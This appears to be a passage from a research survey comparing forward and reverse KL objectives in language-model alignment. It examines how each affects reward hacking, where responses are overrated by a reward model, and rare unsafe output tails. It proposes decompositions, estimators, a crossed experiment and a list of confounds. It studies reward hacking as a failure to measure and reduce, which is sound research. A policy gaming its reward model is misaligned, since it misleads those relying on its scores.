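These experiments test overrated responses directly, and they are more convincing than a single example because they cover a range of models and reward models. But the method uses only the reward model's scores, so it can't distinguish a rare excellent answer from a rare overrated one. In both cases, the shortage of high scores pushes α toward the exponential rule, which is the dangerous choice if the answer is overrated. The estimate of κ is also noisy with fewer than about 50 samples.

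Hsu and colleagues did not test unsafe responses, and the linear rule may leave more of them. The table applies each rule to the three-response example at β = 1. For the linear rule, the scores are shifted so that the lowest is zero.

| Rule | Overrated | Unsafe | Average true reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exponential weights | 2.0% | 0.05% | −0.021 |
| Linear weights, as in Best-of-Tails | 0.18% | 0.25% | −0.009 |
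| Exact optimum under a χ² penalty | 0.40% | 0% | −0.004 |

The linear rule cuts the overrated share by a factor of 11 but leaves five times as many unsafe responses. The last row differs because the exact optimum subtracts a constant from every score before weighting and gives zero probability to any response whose weight would then be negative. Best-of-Tails rescales the weights without subtracting the constant. In this example, the χ² penalty itself both limits hacking and removes the tail, provided that the reward model scores the unsafe response low.

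## Measurements that separate the two effects

Repairing the reward, filtering the target and changing the divergence act on different causes of bad responses. A trained policy's overall rate of bad responses combines the effects of these causes, so it can't be used alone to tell whether forward KL contributed.

### Base share, tilt and fit

For any set S of responses to a prompt, write π(S) for the total probability that a distribution gives to the set. Then

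π_θ(S) = π_ref(S) × [π*(S)/π_ref(S)] × [π_θ(S)/π*(S)]

The equation holds because π_ref(S) and π*(S) cancel. Its first term, the base share, is the fraction of the base model's outputs that fall in S. The tilt factor, π*(S)/π_ref(S), is how much the reward model and β would multiply that share if training reached its target exactly. The fit factor, π_θ(S)/π*(S), is how far the trained policy's share ended up above or below the target share.

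In the earlier example with an ordinary, an overrated and an unsafe response at β = 1, training might produce two imperfect policies, whose figures here are invented.

| | Base share | Tilt factor | Fit factor, forward KL | Fit factor, reverse KL | Final share, forward KL | Final share, reverse KL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Overrated | 0.1% | 19.9 | 0.75 | 2.0 | 1.5% | 4.0% |
| Unsafe | 1% | 0.049 | 4.1 | 1.2 | 0.2% | 0.06% |

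Both policies hack the reward far more than the base model, and most of that increase comes from the tilt. The forward-KL policy gives unsafe responses a fifth as often as the base model but four times as often as its target.

With the same base model, reward model and β, the forward KL and reverse KL policies can differ only in the fit factor. If mass-covering resists reward hacking, the fit factor for overrated responses should be lower under forward KL than under reverse KL. If it preserves harmful tails, the fit factor for unsafe responses should be higher under forward KL. Both predictions hold for the invented policies, so the two claims can be true together.

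Some responses are both unsafe and overrated. The two claims make opposite predictions about these, so an experiment should count them separately.

A policy that has barely trained can appear to show both effects. The untrained base model has a fit factor of 0.05 for the overrated response and 20 for the unsafe one, so if forward-KL training is merely slower, it will seem to resist reward hacking and preserve the harmful tail. A comparison is of little use unless both policies have moved equally far from the base model.

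### Estimating each factor

The base share is the easiest to estimate, by sampling the base model and labeling the responses. The tilt factor needs no trained policy either, because it equals

average of exp(r/β) over base responses in S ÷ average of exp(r/β) over all base responses

*Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2026) applied this kind of reweighting to 8,192 base responses for each of 128 prompts. The experiments in *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* suggest that about 1,000 responses per prompt are usually enough to estimate the exact target's average score and its divergence from the base model. The estimates converge more slowly when β is small, because a few high-scoring responses then receive most of the weight.

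Reweighting base-model samples can miss rare, overrated responses. Suppose a response has a base probability of 10⁻⁵ and scores 3 points above everything else. At β = 0.3, the target gives it a probability of about 18%, but there is a 92% chance that none of 8,192 samples will include it. Reweighting n samples also cannot show a divergence above log n, which is 9.0 nats for 8,192 samples, however far the real target is from the base model.

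A policy that has learned the hack produces the overrated response often, so its samples can be used to estimate the share of the base model's responses that fall in S. The estimate is the average of π_ref(y)/π_θ(y) over those samples, with responses outside S counted as zero. Multiplying each term by exp(r(y)/β)/Z before averaging estimates the target's share instead, though estimating Z may also require samples from both models.

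The fit factor then requires only the trained policy's own share, which comes from sampling and labeling its responses. There is also a summary of the whole fit. Rearranging the identity for penalized reward gives

KL(π_θ‖π*) = log Z + KL(π_θ‖π_ref) − E_π[r]/β

and every term on the right can come from samples. But this number can't replace the fit factors for particular sets, because even a large relative excess of unsafe responses barely changes it.

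### Counting rare unsafe responses

Ordinary safety benchmarks take one or a few responses per prompt and would miss most of a tail. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell and colleagues measured how much these benchmarks miss. They gave five safety-trained models 313 harmful queries from the StrongREJECT benchmark, with no jailbreak. For each query, they took one response by greedy decoding and 10,000 random samples at temperature 1, which leaves the model's probabilities unchanged. They used a classifier to identify harmful responses.

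| Model | Harmful greedy response | At least one harmful response in 10,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 16.6% of queries | 99.5% of queries |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1.6% | 74.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1.6% | 63.9% |
| Phi-4 | 1.0% | 27.1% |
| Olmo-3-7B | 0.3% | 17.9% |

The models' ranking depended on the number of samples. Llama-3.1-8B gave harmful responses to fewer queries than Qwen2.5-7B at first, but to more of them beyond about 1,000 samples per query. A comparison of forward and reverse KL could flip in the same way.

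Marking a query as unsafe if any of its 10,000 responses is judged harmful makes the measure very sensitive to false alarms. A judge that wrongly flagged one harmless response in 10,000 would mark 63% of queries as unsafe for a perfectly safe model. But even if the 17.9% of queries marked unsafe for Olmo were all false alarms, spread evenly over the queries, the judge would be making only about one per 50,000 responses, too few to explain the results for Llama or Qwen. The judge might wrongly flag other models' refusals more often, though.

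Ten thousand samples per query is expensive, so Angell and colleagues used importance sampling. They drew responses y_1, …, y_k from a proposal model q, which produces harmful outputs more often than the model under test, and corrected for the difference:

estimated probability of harm = (1/k) · Σ_i h(y_i) · π_θ(y_i)/q(y_i)

Let h be 1 for a harmful response and 0 for a harmless one. Suppose harmful responses have a total probability of 10⁻⁴ under the tested model and 20% under the proposal. Among 500 samples from the proposal, about 100 are harmful. Each has an average weight of 0.0005, so the estimate is about 100 × 0.0005 / 500 = 10⁻⁴, which is the correct value. If the 500 samples came from the tested model instead, there would be a 95% chance that none were harmful.

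The method matched brute-force estimates with 10 to 20 times fewer samples. Its estimates are correct on average for any proposal that can produce every harmful response the tested model can. But if the proposal almost never produces some kind of harm, a typical estimate will be too low. This matters when comparing two policies, because a proposal that resembles one more closely may miss more of the other's harmful tail.

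Distinguishing a harmful rate of 1 in 10,000 from a rate of 2 in 10,000 takes about 250,000 ordinary samples per policy, at the usual 5% significance level and 80% power. Importance sampling might reduce this to between 12,500 and 25,000, which would make the comparison much more practical.

The estimated probability of harm also depends on how a query is worded. The researchers had another model reword 309 of the queries in 25 ways without making them adversarial, and the estimate often changed by orders of magnitude. For one query about spreading xenophobic attitudes, the estimate for Qwen2.5-7B went from 0.02% to 45%. Policies trained with different KL directions should therefore be tested on the same rewordings and compared query by query.

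The study compares five finished models that differ in data, size and training, so the table cannot show whether forward KL gave any of them a larger tail.

### True reward against distance from the base model

Researchers usually measure reward hacking by plotting true reward against KL(π_θ‖π_ref). Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) established this method in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. They used a reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of human judgment, trained smaller reward models on its labels, and optimized GPT-3-style policies against the smaller models. As the policies moved away from the base model, the score from the large model rose and then fell, while the score from the small model kept rising.

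For reinforcement learning, they fitted the formula that Rafailov and colleagues later applied to DPO. For best-of-n, again with d for the square root of the KL divergence and a and b for fitted constants, they found

R(d) = d(a − b · d)

This curve peaks at d = a/(2b), and the one for reinforcement learning peaks at log d = a/b − 1.

A gap between the reward model's score and the true reward doesn't by itself show hacking. If the true reward and the reward model's error are independent, normally distributed and have equal variance, half of any gain in the score is a gain in true reward, and the true reward never falls. Gao and colleagues observed declines in true reward, so their errors can't have met all of these conditions.

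The researchers also warned against using KL to compare optimization methods. Reinforcement learning used far more KL than best-of-n for a similar amount of optimization, partly because a policy can change in ways unrelated to the reward. The two methods looked more alike when they plotted true reward against the small reward model's score, though reinforcement learning still started with a wider gap between the two scores and peaked at a higher true reward.

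Aouad and colleagues revised these laws in September 2026 by asking how the amount of preference data limits the gain. In their theoretical model, true rewards are normally distributed with standard deviation σ. No policy within K nats of the base model, informed by M human comparisons, can gain more than

σ · √(2 · min{K, log(1 + 2pM)})

where p is the fraction of responses that are relevant to a given prompt. The intuition is that M comparisons involve at most 2M responses, of which about 2pM are relevant, and the best of N normal draws lies roughly √(2 log N) standard deviations above average. If 2pM is 1,000, the ceiling is 3.7 standard deviations, and moving more than 6.9 nats from the base model can't raise it. The bound doesn't say that true reward falls beyond that point, only that the data can't support further gains.

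Aouad and colleagues tested how the best true reward under best-of-n depends on M, the number of comparisons used to train the reward model. They used a 70-billion-parameter model as a stand-in for the true reward and trained reward models of 0.6 to 4 billion parameters on 600 to 300,000 comparisons. For the smallest reward model with noiseless labels, √(log M) and log M fit almost equally well (R² = 0.992 and 0.990), and both fit far better than √M (0.803) or M (0.571). With noiseless labels, √(log M) fit better than log M for the larger reward models. Growth is slow in either case, and √(log M) rises by only 40% when the data increases 500-fold.

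The results were similar when they replaced best-of-n with the exact tilt, computed by reweighting base responses. They trained no policies, so their tilt curves reflect the base share and the tilt factor but not the fit factor. If a forward-KL and a reverse-KL policy share a reward model and a base model, each policy's distance from such a curve measures how its imperfect fit changed the average true reward.

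Rare harm hardly affects these curves. An unsafe response with a true reward of −3 and a probability of 10⁻⁴ contributes only −0.0003 to the average. To measure both effects, an experiment therefore needs the tail estimates as well as the curves.

### A crossed experiment

The experiment that would decide the question crosses the direction of the KL divergence with the source of the training responses.

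| | Responses from the base model | Responses from the current policy |
|---|---|---|
| Forward KL | Softmax matching loss | Forward version of f-DPG |
| Reverse KL | EXO | Reverse version of f-DPG |

The reverse-KL version of f-DPG, the method of Go and colleagues, is equivalent to reinforcement learning with a KL penalty. All four runs would use the same base model, reward model, β, prompts and number of scored responses. A stronger reward model or human judges would supply the true reward.

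If the KL direction matters in itself, forward and reverse KL should differ in the same way whether the model trains on base samples or on its own responses. If mass-covering fits look safe only because they train on base samples, the results should differ mainly by sample source. Reverse KL might also lead to reward hacking only when the model trains on its own responses, in which case neither the direction nor the sample source would explain the result alone.

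Repeating the runs with policies of several sizes would test whether limited capacity causes the difference. If it does, the fit factors should approach 1 as the policies grow. Larger policies usually start from different base models, which also changes their targets, so researchers should compute the factors separately for each size, or keep one base model and train adapters (small sets of added weights) of increasing size. Gao and colleagues found that policies with 1.2 and 6 billion parameters reached their peak true reward at almost the same KL, but they had no forward-KL runs.

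A difference could also come from the path that training takes. Kruszewski and colleagues suggest testing this in future work by raising α gradually during training, which moves the policy from near forward KL to near reverse KL. If the final policy resembles one trained at high α throughout, the optimum determines the result, but if it stays more diverse, the path matters. The same test could measure overrated and unsafe responses instead of diversity.

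Researchers would then compare the policies at equal KL from the base model and again at equal reward-model scores, though neither comparison is neutral. The first matches on reverse KL, KL(π_θ‖π_ref), which is more sensitive to newly invented responses than KL(π_ref‖π_θ) is. In the bell-curve example from *Multi-Reward Hacking*, if the policy has already drifted by two standard deviations, adding the distant second peak raises KL(π_ref‖π_θ) by 3% and KL(π_θ‖π_ref) by 31%. The second matches on scores that overrated responses help to raise. A result that holds under both comparisons would be much more convincing.

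### Confounds

Stopping time is probably the most serious confound, because undertraining alone produces the expected pattern. In Gao and colleagues' experiments, adding a KL penalty had about the same effect on true reward as stopping early, although they warn that this may depend on their settings. Researchers should therefore save checkpoints throughout training and compare whole curves.

Decoding settings can hide or distort the tail. A temperature below 1 makes likely tokens more likely and unlikely tokens rarer. If one token decides whether a response is unsafe, a temperature of 0.8 cuts a probability of 1% to 0.32% and a probability of 0.1% to 0.018%, so a tenfold difference between two policies becomes eighteenfold. Ji and colleagues used this temperature throughout. Kruszewski and colleagues sampled at temperature 1 but kept only the most likely tokens making up 99% of the probability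 at each step, which would remove many rare unsafe continuations. The fit factor should be measured at temperature 1 with no tokens cut off, because the target distribution is defined that way.

A judge's error rate can exceed the rate of harmful responses it is used to measure. Suppose two policies have true harmful rates of 0.01% and 0.05%, and the judge wrongly flags 0.1% of harmless responses. The measured rates are then about 0.11% and 0.15%, so a fivefold difference shrinks to a factor of about 1.4. Having people check every flagged response would remove most of these false alarms, but it would not catch the harmful responses that the judge misses. For responses that the reward model overrates, the main danger is that the judge shares the reward model's mistakes, because reward hacking then looks like an improvement.

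Both policies need the same number of samples, and enough to include outputs from the tail. Each condition also needs several training runs, because sampling from one trained policy cannot show how much results vary between runs.

### How close published comparisons come

| Study | KL directions | Training responses | Policy sizes | Separate true reward | Unsafe tail |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Go and colleagues | Both | Policy only | 117 million to 1.5 billion | No | No |
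| Ji and colleagues | Both | Base model for both, policy for reverse only | One per task | Yes, for film reviews | No |
| Kruszewski and colleagues | Close to both | Policy only | 7 billion | Exact checker | No |
| Zhao and colleagues | Reverse only | Policy and proposal | 135 million and 1 billion, with different reward models | No | Yes, as defined by the reward model |

None of these studies measures overrated and unsafe responses in the same policies. The three self-distillation studies compared both KL directions on safety, but they had no reward model to hack and reported average harm rates. The distribution-matching methods mostly changed other parts of training along with the KL direction, or didn't use forward KL at all.

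Two further papers compare forward and reverse KL as penalties during training, rather than as objectives for fitting a fixed target. *Unifying Stable Optimization and Reference Regularization in RLHF* (2026) compares them in the penalty that keeps each update close to the policy that generated the samples. Forward KL made learning steadier but gave lower final performance. *Future-KL Regularized GRPO* (2026) compares them in the penalty that keeps the policy close to the base model, and reports better results with reverse KL on mathematics problems.

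Ji and colleagues come closest to the crossed design, because their PPO runs fill a third cell. On Reddit summaries, switching from forward to reverse KL on base samples raised the GPT-4 win rate by 23 points, while switching from EXO on base samples to PPO on the policy's own samples lowered it by 12. With 100 posts, each win rate has a standard error of about 5 points, so the 23-point difference is fairly reliable but the 12-point one is not. PPO also differs from EXO in more than its samples. Testing the missing cell, forward KL on the policy's own responses, would show whether the direction of the KL still matters once a policy can find the reward model's errors itself.
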